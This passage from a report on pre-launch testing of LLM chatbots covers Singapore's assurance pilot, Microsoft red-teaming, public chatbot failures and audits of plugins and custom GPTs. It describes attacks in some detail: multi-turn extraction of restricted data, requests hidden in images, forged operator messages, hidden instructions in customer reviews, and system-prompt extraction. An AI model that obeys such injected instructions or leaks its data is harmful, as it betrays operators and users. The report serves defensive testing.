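However, monitoring finds a failure only after it has reached someone. If the chatbot handles 2,000 dosage conversations a month and states a dose in 3% of them, about 14 customers a week receive one. A pharmacist who reads a random 50 of those conversations each week has a 78% chance of seeing at least one failure in the first week. By then, most of the 14 will already have their answer. GovTech's teams could fix the failures they found before the public used the chatbots.

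Automated monitoring would be faster, but the pharmacy would first have to test the filter or LLM judge that the monitoring relies on. The pharmacy needs both monitoring and nightly tests, and a failure that monitoring finds during the day can be added to that night's test.

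## What happened when specialists tested operators' applications

GovTech could test its chatbots with its own staff. Operators without their own testers can hire a specialist firm. Much of the public information about these tests comes from Singapore, where the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot from February to May 2025.

### Singapore's pilot

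The pilot paired 17 organizations with 16 testing firms. Each application had to be live or intended for launch, and the tester had to be independent of whoever built or ran it. The applications included a bank's email writer, a scam checker and a tool for screening job candidates.

Of the 17 applications in the pilot, nine were in full production, seven were in beta or open to a limited group, and only one was still in testing, according to the AI Verify Foundation. The pilot is therefore better evidence of how specialists test than of what operators do before launch. Only five of the applications served the public, as the pharmacy's chatbot would. For 12 of the 17, a person checked or used the output before it took effect.

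The operators chose which risks mattered most:

| Risk | Applications |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate or incomplete output | 15 |
| Breach of rules specific to the use | 9 |
| Undesirable content | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 5 |
| Unfair bias | 5 |
| Security | 3 |
| Inappropriate disclosure of data | 3 |
| Too little transparency for users | 1 |

Security may have ranked low because only staff used most of the applications, but internal applications can still need security testing. At a high-tech manufacturer, the testing firm Vulcan tried to make an internal knowledge bot reveal trade secrets, since an employee could try the same thing.

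Ten tests simulated users, nine used data written for the particular application, and seven included red teaming. Five apparently used public benchmarks, though the chart mislabels that bar. Finding or creating suitable test data was the most common obstacle, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. Five cases involved trouble with access to the application or its speed, and five involved trouble with confidentiality.

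The foundation's report gives inconsistent counts of how the replies were graded. In its text, 14 tests used LLM judges, 13 used people and 10 used fixed rules, but the totals in its table are 13, 14 and 9. The discrepancy matters little, because on either count at least ten of the 17 tests must have used both people and LLM judges. People graded small, specialized tests and checked the judges' verdicts.

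Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Most used a few hundred test cases, about as many as the pharmacy's test, so even if a test found no failures, the true failure rate could still be around 1%.

The pilot does not show how many of the applications failed, because the organizers did not ask for the results. The participants also volunteered, and an operator that expects an embarrassing result is less likely to volunteer. The testing firms had services to sell. Several of them contributed guest articles to the report, and one of these articles contains the mistaken figure of 10,000 prompts for detecting rare failures, which IMDA later repeated in the Starter Kit.

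### An airport's chatbot

Changi Airport's AskMax answers travelers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. It screens each question, searches the airport's own information, writes an answer with a language model and reviews it before sending. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes how two firms tested AskMax in quite different ways.

PRISM Eval, a Paris firm, attacked a copy of the chatbot with about 27,000 prompts in six categories, including illegal activities and social engineering. The firm's software sends a hostile prompt and uses the reply to refine the next one. An LLM judge scored the replies from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack.

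PRISM's software reports the average number of steps it needed to get a harmful answer. This sensibly measures how hard an application is to break, but there is no accepted standard for how many steps are enough. PRISM compared AskMax with ordinary language models on its leaderboard, which was a poor comparison because AskMax also had documents and filters. The results had to be judged against the airport's own expectations.

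Guardrails AI simulated ordinary travelers by generating about 100 conversations on each topic from the airport's knowledge base and running them on a copy of AskMax. One automated judge split the replies into separate claims and checked each against the knowledge base, a second checked for toxic language, and a third for over-refusal. Getting the judges to match the airport's criteria took three or four rounds of changes. Reviewers then checked a sample of the verdicts from every topic.

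The AI Verify Foundation describes 100 conversations per topic as statistically robust, which overstates what that sample can show. Even if all 100 were independent and none had failed, the true failure rate on that topic could still be as high as about 3%. The test also based both its questions and its correct answers on the airport's knowledge base, so it would probably have missed an outdated entry there.

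The case study doesn't include AskMax's failure rate on either test, but it reports that recurring patterns in the simulated conversations led the team to change its priorities partway through.

### A hospital's summarizer

Changi General Hospital used a language model to summarize reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples and recommend when each patient should return, following American guidelines. The hospital hoped to eventually use the model without a person checking every summary, so it needed an automated evaluation it could trust. It had been using an off-the-shelf score for summary quality. Such a score can give every fact the same weight, so a summary could score well even with the wrong number of polyps.

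AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the consultancy SoftServe tested the facts and the recommendation separately:

1. The hospital changed its prompt so that the application also listed eight key facts in a fixed format.
2. A program compared these facts with the correct ones for about 100 anonymized reports, which medical experts had helped to label.
3. The program compared the application's recommendation with the experts', and also with the one the guidelines required. SoftServe had written the guidelines out as code for this purpose.
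4. The program looked for contradictions, such as a size for the largest adenoma (a type of polyp) in a report that found none.

Some recommendations were correct even though the application had got a fact wrong, because several criteria in the guidelines can lead to the same recommendation. A test that checked only the recommendation would have passed those cases, but the same error might have led to the wrong advice for another patient.

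The test itself had faults. SoftServe's code left out some unusual cases, and nobody did a planned check for contradictions in the experts' answers. The case study reports that extracting facts one at a time was much more accurate than extracting all eight at once. But the answer key seems to have included the facts extracted one at a time, which would make the comparison circular.

The whole exercise took about 30 hours. The hospital kept the scores confidential. According to the case study, 100 reports can't represent the variety of real ones, and measuring accuracy in real use might take 1,000.

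SoftServe mostly did not need an LLM judge because the questions had definite answers. The pharmacy could likewise check answers about opening hours and stock against its branch list and stock database, and use an LLM judge only for the dosage rule.

Other applications in the pilot were harder to grade. In AI Verify Foundation's *HTX x Knovel* (2025), the testers struggled to separate useful inferences from invented facts because the assistant often drew conclusions that its sources didn't state. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with a Malaysian customer-service chatbot, where the acceptable answer depended on local culture and legal precedent. The operator had to give the testers sample prompts on these subjects before they could write realistic attacks.

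### Singapore Airlines' search assistant

IMDA also arranged for the testing firm Resaro to examine an assistant on Singapore Airlines' public website that answers questions about travel with the airline. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* explains the method in more detail than most of the pilot's case studies.

The airline had already tested the assistant with questions from its business units. It gave Resaro those questions with the correct answers and the documents they came from. Resaro added misspellings and synonyms to some and had a language model write others. The final set had 2,800 questions, about two-thirds of them fully synthetic.

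To grade an answer, one language model split it into claims, and a judge compared these with the claims in the correct answer. Precision is the share of the assistant's claims that the correct answer supports. Recall is the share of the correct answer's claims that the assistant included. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

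The F1 score gives every claim equal weight. If the correct answer is that a traveler needs a visa and a passport valid for six months, and the assistant mentions only the passport, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and the F1 score is about 0.67. The score would be the same if the assistant had left a trivial detail out of another two-part answer. Resaro recognizes this problem and suggests giving important claims more weight in future. It also suggests running each question several times, because the assistant's answers vary.

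Resaro then ran component tests on the search step and the model that wrote the answers. It left out adversarial attacks on the grounds that the airline's guardrails already dealt with them, but the published account gives no independent evidence of this. Resaro published no scores either, so readers can learn from its method but can't judge how accurate the assistant was.

### Findings from the later sandbox

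Singapore turned the pilot into a permanent program, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Operators and testers choose each other, agree on commercial terms and have up to three months to finish the work. They must publish a case study, but the program doesn't give regulatory approval, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies.

By May 2026, the total had reached 30 applications in 14 sectors (AI Verify Foundation, 2026). This probably includes the pilot, since the pilot's 17 applications and the latest group's 13 add up to 30. Singapore also announced that month a program to accredit testing firms, which should help operators that can't judge a tester's competence themselves.

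Some of the newer case studies disclose what went wrong. The most informative one concerns City Developments, a property company whose managers use a chatbot to look up figures on real estate, hotels and finance. Each account gives access to only some of these subjects, and the chatbot was supposed to check a user's permissions before retrieving anything. Knovel Engineering tested it before launch in about 1,000 interactions, using seven accounts and four subject areas.

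Direct attacks generally failed. The chatbot refused an indirect request for restricted data at the start of a conversation, but complied with the same request after the tester had asked several legitimate questions. According to the AI Verify Foundation, neither a long conversation nor indirect wording was enough on its own. Testers also got restricted details by stating them slightly wrong and letting the chatbot correct them.

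The pharmacy should try both methods. A tester could ask five questions about stock, mention a wrong dose in passing, and see whether the chatbot corrects it.

Knovel also found that the chatbot sometimes answered "unknown" when the database held the figure, and that it sometimes gave inconsistent numbers. But Knovel's example of inconsistency, a lease length of 0.02 years in one answer and 0.0177 in another, looks like rounding.

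City Developments fixed the permission problem and the inconsistent figures, and Knovel tested the chatbot again. Both fixes worked, but the chatbot now refused to explain how it had reached its answers, though it had explained them properly before. This is good evidence for IMDA's advice to rerun the full test set after a fix. The case study gives no figure for how many of the 1,000 interactions leaked data.

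Another sandbox test examined a JobStreet feature that tells job seekers how well they fit a vacancy. The testing firm AIDX invented candidates, and JobStreet's parent company, SEEK, matched them with real vacancies. To test for bias, AIDX copied each profile, changed one attribute such as race or gender, and had an LLM judge score how much the advice changed. AIDX used about 5,000 profiles for this but didn't test for bias by age, nationality, marital status or disability.

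The AI Verify Foundation reports that strict guardrails could make the feature's advice so neutral that it was less useful. It publishes no bias scores for the feature.

### Microsoft's record of 100 products

A team of specialists at Microsoft has attacked the company's AI products since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* reports that the team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products by October 2024. Apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and AI assistants called copilots 15%, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. About three-quarters of the products were therefore built around a model, as operators' applications are.

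The team starts with the harm a product could do in its setting and works backwards to ways of causing it. The same model poses more risk when it summarizes patient records than when it helps with fiction. A small model may not understand requests in unusual encodings, so testing it with them could waste time.

Simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones. One model that could read images usually refused a typed request for help with something illegal, but often complied when the testers put the request in a picture. In one operation, the team carried out a multi-step attack that it could not have found by testing the model alone. It used prompts in a less common language to discover an application's internal functions, planted instructions that made the application write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

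Some serious faults had nothing to do with the model. A video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, and an attacker could have reached the company's internal systems by uploading a malicious file. A scanner such as garak would almost certainly have missed this flaw.

The team also posed as users who meant no harm, including people who were grieving or considering self-harm. Bullwinkel, Minnich and their colleagues argue that a harmful reply is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it. The pharmacy's hard gate on plain dosage questions follows the same reasoning.

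Automation let the team try more attacks and repeat them often enough to estimate how likely a failure was. People still had to decide which risks mattered, plan attacks on whole systems and recognize new kinds of harm. LLM judges worked well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but were less reliable on medicine and cybersecurity, so the team brought in experts. In a test for gender bias, the team generated 50 images for each prompt, and people labeled them by hand.

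The paper is Microsoft's account of its own work, and Microsoft chose which five case studies to publish. The paper doesn't report how many products had serious faults or how many faults Microsoft fixed before launch. It is still strong evidence that skilled testers find problems that standard tools miss, because it describes specific examples.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried a broader form of testing in its program Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* explains the program's three levels: model testing checks the capabilities claimed for a system, red teaming looks for unexpected behavior, and field testing examines everyday use.

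Field testing is the most interesting addition, since the airport and airline tests relied heavily on synthetic questions. Real users may ask things that neither the operator nor a language model would think of.

ARIA combines its measurements into a score called the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. NIST (2025) arranges the inputs to this score in "measurement trees", which an organization can adapt to its needs, and considers the technique very promising for future evaluations. The pilot report mainly documents the procedure, and seven applications are too few to estimate how often operators' applications fail. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning such evaluations.

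### What each side supplied

The Singapore case studies give a rough idea of how the work divided:

| Application and tester | Operator's time | Tester's time |
|---|---|---|
| AskMax, PRISM Eval | About 50 hours, plus about a week for the chatbot's developer | About 50 hours |
| Hospital summarizer, SoftServe | About 30 hours, shared with the tester | Included in the 30 hours |
| City Developments chatbot, Knovel | About 50 hours | About 240 hours, including the retest |
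| JobStreet feature, AIDX | 4 workdays | 40 workdays |

JobStreet's four days probably understate the operator's share of the work, because they cover only the test environment and some code. AIDX spent up to 12 days understanding the feature and discussing the test, presumably with SEEK's staff.

The specialists brought attack software, methods for generating thousands of realistic questions, and experience in building and checking judges. They also knew which measures could help locate a fault. Singapore Airlines already had a test set and had fixed problems it found, but it still wanted Resaro's help with choosing and interpreting metrics. On AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* page, Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS says running tests is easy but knowing which to run and what the results mean is hard.

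The specialists could not supply all the knowledge and data that testing required. The airport had to say which topics its chatbot covered and what counted as a wrongful refusal. The hospital had to provide patient reports and experts to label them. Knovel's testers listed their lack of financial expertise as a difficulty, although they still found the permission fault. Operators also controlled access. SEEK had to run AIDX's test cases itself and send back the replies.

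A specialist could likewise write better attacks than the pharmacy's own staff, but would need a pharmacist to say which replies amount to dosage advice. That could take more time than the pharmacy expects. The AI Verify Foundation found that organizations understood why experts should take part but underestimated how much work the experts would have to do. Changi General Hospital had trouble getting enough time from its busy clinicians to label new cases after each improvement, so the pharmacy should set aside its pharmacist's hours for retests as well as for the first test.

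## Failures of live chatbots and audits of deployed applications

Operators helped the specialists in Singapore's pilot. Customers, journalists and academic researchers rarely get such help, but anyone can type questions into a live chatbot, which is how people discovered the best-known failures.

### Wrong answers to ordinary questions

On 11 November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare by applying within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website that contradicted it. Moffatt flew at full fare and applied within the 90 days but did not get the discount. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the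 chatbot.

Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot is just part of the airline's website. He found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

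Rivers concluded that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". He based this on the contradiction between the chatbot and the webpage. He doesn't mention testing in the ruling, so it is only an inference that the airline didn't test the chatbot. A tester could have caught the error by asking the chatbot whether a customer can claim the fare after flying and comparing the answer with the policy page.

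Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what technology its chatbot used, though people often cite the case as an example of a language model inventing a policy. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the reply could just as well have been a sentence that someone at the airline wrote and nobody checked.

New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot for owners of small businesses, in October 2023. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of its business web pages, according to THE CITY (2024), a local newsroom. In March 2024, The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* first reported that the chatbot told employers they could take their workers' tips and told landlords they could discriminate by source of income. TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly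 bad information* reported that it also said shops could refuse cash, although the city had banned this practice in 2020.

These errors appeared without any adversarial prompting. Quartz noted that, according to the city's own website, landlords have been barred since 2008 from rejecting tenants over lawful sources of income, including rental assistance, with some exceptions. The city would very probably have found the problem by asking the chatbot fifty questions about tips, rent and cash and having the agencies that enforce those rules check the answers. The search step may have missed the right page, or the model may have ignored it, and only component tests could show which happened.

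The city replied that it had marked the chatbot as a pilot and told users to double-check its answers. It then strengthened the warning, telling visitors not to use the replies as legal or professional advice, which left little reason to ask the chatbot about city rules. Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams conceded the chatbot was "wrong in some areas". He left it online and, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), said it needed real-world experience to improve.

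Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, accused the city of releasing software that was "unproven without oversight" (NYU's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*). Her criticism is an outsider's judgment and doesn't establish which tests the city ran. The mayor's remark, however, suggests he expected the public to find some of the errors.

The chatbot was still running when his term ended. In January 2026, 22 months after the first report, his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down. He called it "unusable" and said that ending it would help close a budget gap, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

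### A tested chatbot that changed

Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association offered in the United States, had gone through more testing than most operators could afford. Researchers wrote its replies in advance and evaluated it in a randomized trial with about 700 women. Cass, the company that ran the software, later added a feature that generated new answers.

In May 2023, as the National Eating Disorders Association was preparing to close its human-staffed helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that the association's chatbot, Tessa, had advised her to count calories, weigh herself regularly and lose weight. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, but a general safety classifier would probably have allowed it because it is harmless to many dieters.

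The association took Tessa offline within days. It said that it hadn't known about the new feature and wouldn't have approved it, while Cass said that their contract covered the change. The trial had tested the scripted version, so its results didn't apply to the one that Maxwell used. IMDA advises repeating the tests after a significant change, which an operator can do only if its supplier announces the change. In Tessa's case, a single question about how to lose weight might have been enough to reveal the problem.

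### A car for a dollar and a talking bear

In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, discovered that its sales chatbot would write computer code. Fullpath, a company that serves car dealers, had built the chatbot on ChatGPT. One visitor, Chris Bakke, instructed it to agree with anything the customer said and to call every offer legally binding. It then accepted his offer of $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe. The dealership removed the chatbot, and Bakke didn't get the car.

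A tester could have found this in a few minutes by sending adversarial messages. It isn't known whether Fullpath or the dealership had tried any. Each may have assumed the other had, a risk whenever an operator buys a finished chatbot.

A more serious failure involved Kumma, the toymaker FoloToy's teddy bear with a built-in voice chatbot. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. In November 2025, the PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, reported that the bear had told testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and had discussed sexual practices in detail. Its safeguards weakened as conversations went on.

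OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access for breaking its policies. FoloToy stopped selling the bear, then put it back on sale later that month after what it described as a week of review and testing. Any earlier tests it ran are not public.

Asking a list of single questions might have revealed the advice about matches, but finding the sexual content probably required conversations as long as a child's play session.

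### From single cases to rates

These cases prove that such failures happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar chatbots worked well or failed without anyone reporting it. News coverage also favors funny or shocking failures. A customer who gets slightly wrong dosing advice from a pharmacy's chatbot may never find out.

In an audit, researchers first choose a sample of applications and then test them all in the same way, so they can calculate what share fail. But the tests have to suit every application in the sample. An outsider doesn't know a pharmacy chatbot's dosage rule, for example, and couldn't use it to test a travel assistant anyway. Auditors have therefore concentrated on failures that are easy to recognize in any application, especially revealing the system prompt.

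### Chatbot plugins on 10,000 websites

Small businesses often add a chatbot to their website by installing a plugin, a ready-made component that passes messages between the visitor and a rented model. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 such plugins in *When AI Meets the Web*. In a public archive of web pages from August 2024, they found 10,417 websites that used one of these plugins. The number had grown to 17,474 by April 2025. They left out the more expensive customer-service platforms that large companies tend to use.

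They found two main weaknesses. The first was in how some plugins stored the conversation. A language model has no memory, so the software must resend the earlier messages with each new one. Eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 of the websites, kept these messages in the visitor's browser and didn't check whether the visitor had altered them. An attacker could insert fake messages from the chatbot and, in seven of the eight plugins, from the operator.

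To measure the effect on live websites, Kaya and colleagues tried to extract the system prompts of 300 randomly chosen chatbots that used the most popular plugin. Simply asking for the prompt worked on 1% of them, forged operator messages on 56%, and forged chatbot messages on 55%. Together, the methods extracted prompts from 219 chatbots (73%).

The researchers tested more harmful attacks in a laboratory rather than on real businesses. They rebuilt the plugins' main functions as a sales assistant for water bottles and tested eleven models. The attacker tried to get free computer code in one task, much as visitors did at the Chevrolet dealership, and to make the chatbot post a malicious link in the company's internal chat in the other. The table gives the average success rates.

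| Attacker's aim | Apparent sender of the instructions | Lax system prompt | Prompt with a general ban on unrelated tasks | Prompt that also bans coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get computer code | Visitor | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Get computer code | Chatbot (forged) | 59% | 38% | 15% |
| Get computer code | Operator (forged; OpenAI models only) | 98% | 62% | 24% |
| Post a malicious link | Visitor | 37% | 38% | 37% |
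| Post a malicious link | Chatbot (forged) | 48% | 67% | 71% |
| Post a malicious link | Operator (forged; OpenAI models only) | 30% | 40% | 60% |

A stricter prompt helped a great deal against requests for code but not against misuse of the tool. The visitor's messages got the link posted more than a third of the time regardless of the prompt. An operator who tested only whether the chatbot stayed on topic would have missed this problem. When Kaya and colleagues strengthened the instructions for the tools themselves, attack success fell by between 40% and 75%.

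The results behind these averages differed widely between models. With the lax prompt, an ordinary visitor's request for code succeeded only on two Gemini models and never on the OpenAI or Anthropic models. Each combination had only ten runs, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to choosing a model now.

The second weakness allowed indirect prompt injection. Fifteen plugins could copy text from the operator's website for the chatbot to use in its answers, but they didn't separate the operator's own text from customers' reviews and comments. An attacker could therefore post a review with hidden instructions and wait for another customer to ask about the product.

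To check how many real chatbots were exposed, Kaya and colleagues randomly chose 100 online shops that had a working chatbot on the most popular plugin. Thirty-six of the shops displayed customer reviews, and the chatbots on 13 of those could repeat details from the reviews. The paper gives the rate as 13%, which is correct for the whole sample, but 36% (13 of 36) is more relevant to an operator whose shop displays reviews. The researchers didn't plant any instructions on real sites, so neither figure is an attack success rate.

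In the laboratory, the researchers planted a review that told the chatbot to search for a rival's water bottles and show the results. With the lax prompt, the chatbot obeyed in 13% of runs when the software labeled the retrieved text as a tool's output, and in 41% when it added the text to the system prompt. Seven of the plugins gave retrieved text the same authority as the operator's instructions.

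If the pharmacy used one of these plugins, its 600 typed questions would not reveal the first weakness. Someone would have to alter the data that the browser sends, or ask the vendor where it stores conversations. A tester can easily check for the second weakness by asking the chatbot what customers complained about in a product's reviews. If the chatbot knows, the pharmacy can exclude reviews from its documents.

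Both weaknesses come from the plugins, so they are poor evidence that the website owners were careless. In October 2024, Kaya and colleagues told the makers of the eight plugins about the forged messages. The most popular plugin had a fix by December, so the 73% extraction rate applies to its earlier version. Another plugin's developer kept the feature because some customers' workflows relied on it, but began logging a warning. The other six had not fixed the problem when the paper appeared. The seven unfixed plugins ran on about 5,700 websites in April 2025, roughly a third of the total.

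The researchers also found signs that many owners paid little attention to their chatbots. About 76% of the extracted system prompts were minor variations on a template, usually the plugin's own. In a separate check of 200 websites, 162 displayed a chatbot, but 37 of those didn't work. In 13 cases, the owner had used up the quota for OpenAI's service. Owners who hadn't noticed that their chatbot was broken were probably not testing its answers regularly.

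### Custom GPTs

OpenAI lets its customers create custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, documents and tools, and publish them in its GPT Store. The creator fills in a form instead of writing code. Because so many of these applications are public and work in the same way, they have been audited more than any other kind.

The newest study, *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, December 2025), tested the 12 top-ranked custom GPTs in each of eight categories, 96 in total. A basic request to print their instructions worked on 80.2% of them. More elaborate attacks, including one that filled the prompt with examples of compliance, worked on up to 84.2% of the 19 that had refused. All the custom GPTs with their own tools or documents revealed details about those tools or documents.

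The disclosure rate was 100% for the category of GPTs made by ChatGPT's own team, though OpenAI may not regard those instructions as secret. The pharmacy might sensibly accept this failure, because its system prompt contains nothing that would hurt anyone if a customer read it, apart from some help to an attacker. But it should never put a password in the prompt, since the audits suggest that someone could extract it.

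Wu and colleagues also tried to make the custom GPTs misuse their tools, counting an attack as successful if any of three attempts worked. Direct requests succeeded on 33% to 48% of the GPTs, depending on the tool. Putting the same instructions in an uploaded file raised the average success rate to 95.4%.

This result is less alarming than it seems. The testers uploaded the file themselves, in their own conversation, so they didn't show that a stranger could plant instructions in the creator's documents. One of the forbidden actions was listing the folders on the computer where the code ran, which may do little harm. The result is still good evidence that a custom GPT is more likely to follow instructions in a file than the same instructions typed into the chat.

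*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei and Xue, 2025) tested a much larger sample of 10,000 custom GPTs, chosen to cover different categories and levels of popularity. Of these, 98.8% revealed their instructions in response to at least one of the test prompts. Many creators had added defensive wording to prevent this, but the basic attacks still worked on 77.5% of the GPTs that had it. Short statements that the instructions were confidential did little. Longer defenses worked better, especially those with examples of hostile questions and how to refuse them.

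They also looked at what the applications did with users' data. Of the 1,568 applications that connected to outside services, 738 passed on what users typed, and eight asked for personal information they didn't need, such as an email address. These practices affect users directly, whereas disclosing a system prompt mainly harms the application's creator. An operator could find such practices before launch by reading its own tool settings.

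In May 2025, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, reported on seven kinds of attack. The share of custom GPTs that failed each was:

| Attack | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| Role-play to obtain dangerous instructions | 96.5% |
| Disclosure of the system prompt | 92.9% |
| Writing a phishing email | 91.2% |
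| Writing another kind of deceptive message to steal passwords | 80.1% |
| Writing malicious code | 69.5% |
| "Reverse psychology" to obtain a list of piracy sites | 51.4% |
| Adopting a persona that ignores all rules | 6.0% |

The paper reports a sample of 14,904 custom GPTs, but its counts for each category add up to only about 4,650. The smaller number is the right denominator, and it is still a large sample. The paper's main finding, that over 95% of the GPTs lacked adequate protection, depends on what counts as adequate. The underlying results are clearer, with 0.47% resisting all seven attacks, 31.36% failing six and 2.47% failing all seven.

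Ogundoyin and colleagues also tried the same prompts on eight of OpenAI's models without an operator's configuration. Each model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but none wrote the phishing email that 91.2% of the custom GPTs wrote. This suggests that customization weakened the models' safeguards. The comparison is uncertain because the researchers identified the model behind some of the custom GPTs by asking the GPTs, and the answers may be wrong. Kaya and colleagues abandoned a similar method after chatbots answered from the operator's documents or instructions.

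A custom GPT that writes a phishing email endangers the public but not necessarily its own users. Rodriguez and colleagues checked 782 custom GPTs against OpenAI's usage policies, which came closer to testing whether applications suit their users. Ogundoyin and colleagues report that over half broke the policies and that the popular ones did no better.

Earlier audits also found that disclosure was common. In 2023, Yu and colleagues reported high success rates for prompt injection on more than 200 custom GPTs, and a later team found that nearly 90% of system prompts were exposed. The underlying models have changed several times since then, so these results are historical, and even the rates from 2025 may not describe the custom GPTs in the store today.

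### Comparing the audits

The audits produced very different rates for what seems to be the same failure, the disclosure of the system prompt:

| Audit | Sample | Attempts on each application | Prompts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, December 2025 | 96 top-ranked custom GPTs | One basic request | 80.2% |
| Kaya and colleagues, November 2025 | 300 random websites with one plugin | A plain request | 1% |
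| The same | The same | The plain request and two kinds of forged message | 73% |
| Wei and Xue, June 2025 | 10,000 custom GPTs | Several prompts | 98.8% |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues, May 2025 | About 4,650 custom GPTs | One prompt written for the purpose | 92.9% |

Some of the variation comes from the number and strength of the attempts. The samples also differ, since the most popular custom GPTs may have more careful creators, while a plugin's default instructions protect or expose thousands of websites at once. An average of these figures would therefore be meaningless. The plugin study is more useful to a website owner than the custom GPT results, but neither gives the failure rate of an airline's or a bank's chatbot.

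Outside tests also may not resemble real use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites two earlier findings on this problem. Harvey and colleagues identified such concerns in a case study of Amazon's customer-service chatbot. Another team found that a model with no history can reply differently to a prompt than a chatbot does in a real user's session, because the chatbot adapts to the user. An auditor with a new account may therefore see better or worse behavior than a regular customer does.

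An outside audit also can't establish whether the operator tested the application. If a custom GPT prints its instructions, its creator may never have tested it, may have tested it and decided that disclosure was harmless, or may have tested it thoroughly before OpenAI changed the model behind it.

An auditor also cannot easily tell whether a chatbot's behavior is accidental or deliberate. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) deals with operators who configure a chatbot to manipulate their own customers. Such an operator could test carefully before launch and count the manipulation as a success.

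Researchers could learn more by combining the two approaches. They could audit a sample of applications, ask the owners which tests they ran before launch, and compare the failure rates of tested and untested applications. None of these audits did this, so the main evidence of how many operators test is still their own accounts.

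## Surveys of how many organizations test before launch

Two commonly cited figures for how many organizations test their AI before launch are a third, from Applause's *State of Digital Quality in AI* (2025), and nearly two-thirds, from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026). Both figures match what respondents answered, but the questions were very different. Applause, a company that tests software for others, asked developers and testers which techniques they used on AI products. The World Economic Forum asked respondents, mostly executives, whether their organization had a process for checking the security of AI tools. Neither organization asked whether an operator had tested its chatbot against its own rules.

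### The questions behind the figures

Five other surveys repeat one of these questions or might seem to answer one. Two are other editions, the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) and Applause's *The State of Digital Quality in Testing AI 2026* (2026). The third is by OneTrust and Information Security Media Group (ISMG), and PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported its results in June 2026. The last two are Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) and the Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025).

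| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answer | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2025 edition | 321, September to October 2024 | Whether the organization has "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them" | 37% yes | Accenture, its partner, sells security consulting |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 edition | 804 in 92 countries, August to October 2025 | The same | 40% review periodically, 24% review once, 29% no, 7% don't know | The same |
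| Applause, 2025 | 619 software professionals | Techniques used to test AI products | 32.5% red teaming or other adversarial testing; 51.5% usability testing; 47.7% black-box testing | Sells testing, including red teaming |
| Applause, 2026 | 1,215 software professionals, February to March 2026 | Techniques used to test AI | 61% human evaluation; 39% human-led red teaming; 33% LLM judges; 23% automated red teaming | The same |
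| OneTrust and ISMG, as reported by PPC Land | 180 executives and security leaders, November 2025 to January 2026 | Main way of validating generative AI | 51% review by a person during use; 16% no formal validation | OneTrust sells software for governing AI |
| Cybersecurity Insiders | 1,253 security and IT professionals, early 2026 | Nothing on testing before launch | None | Netskope, its backer, sells AI security |
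| Cloud Security Alliance | 300 IT and security professionals, summer 2025 | Use, governance and security of AI | No figure for pre-launch testing among its key takeaways | Google paid for it and helped write the questions |

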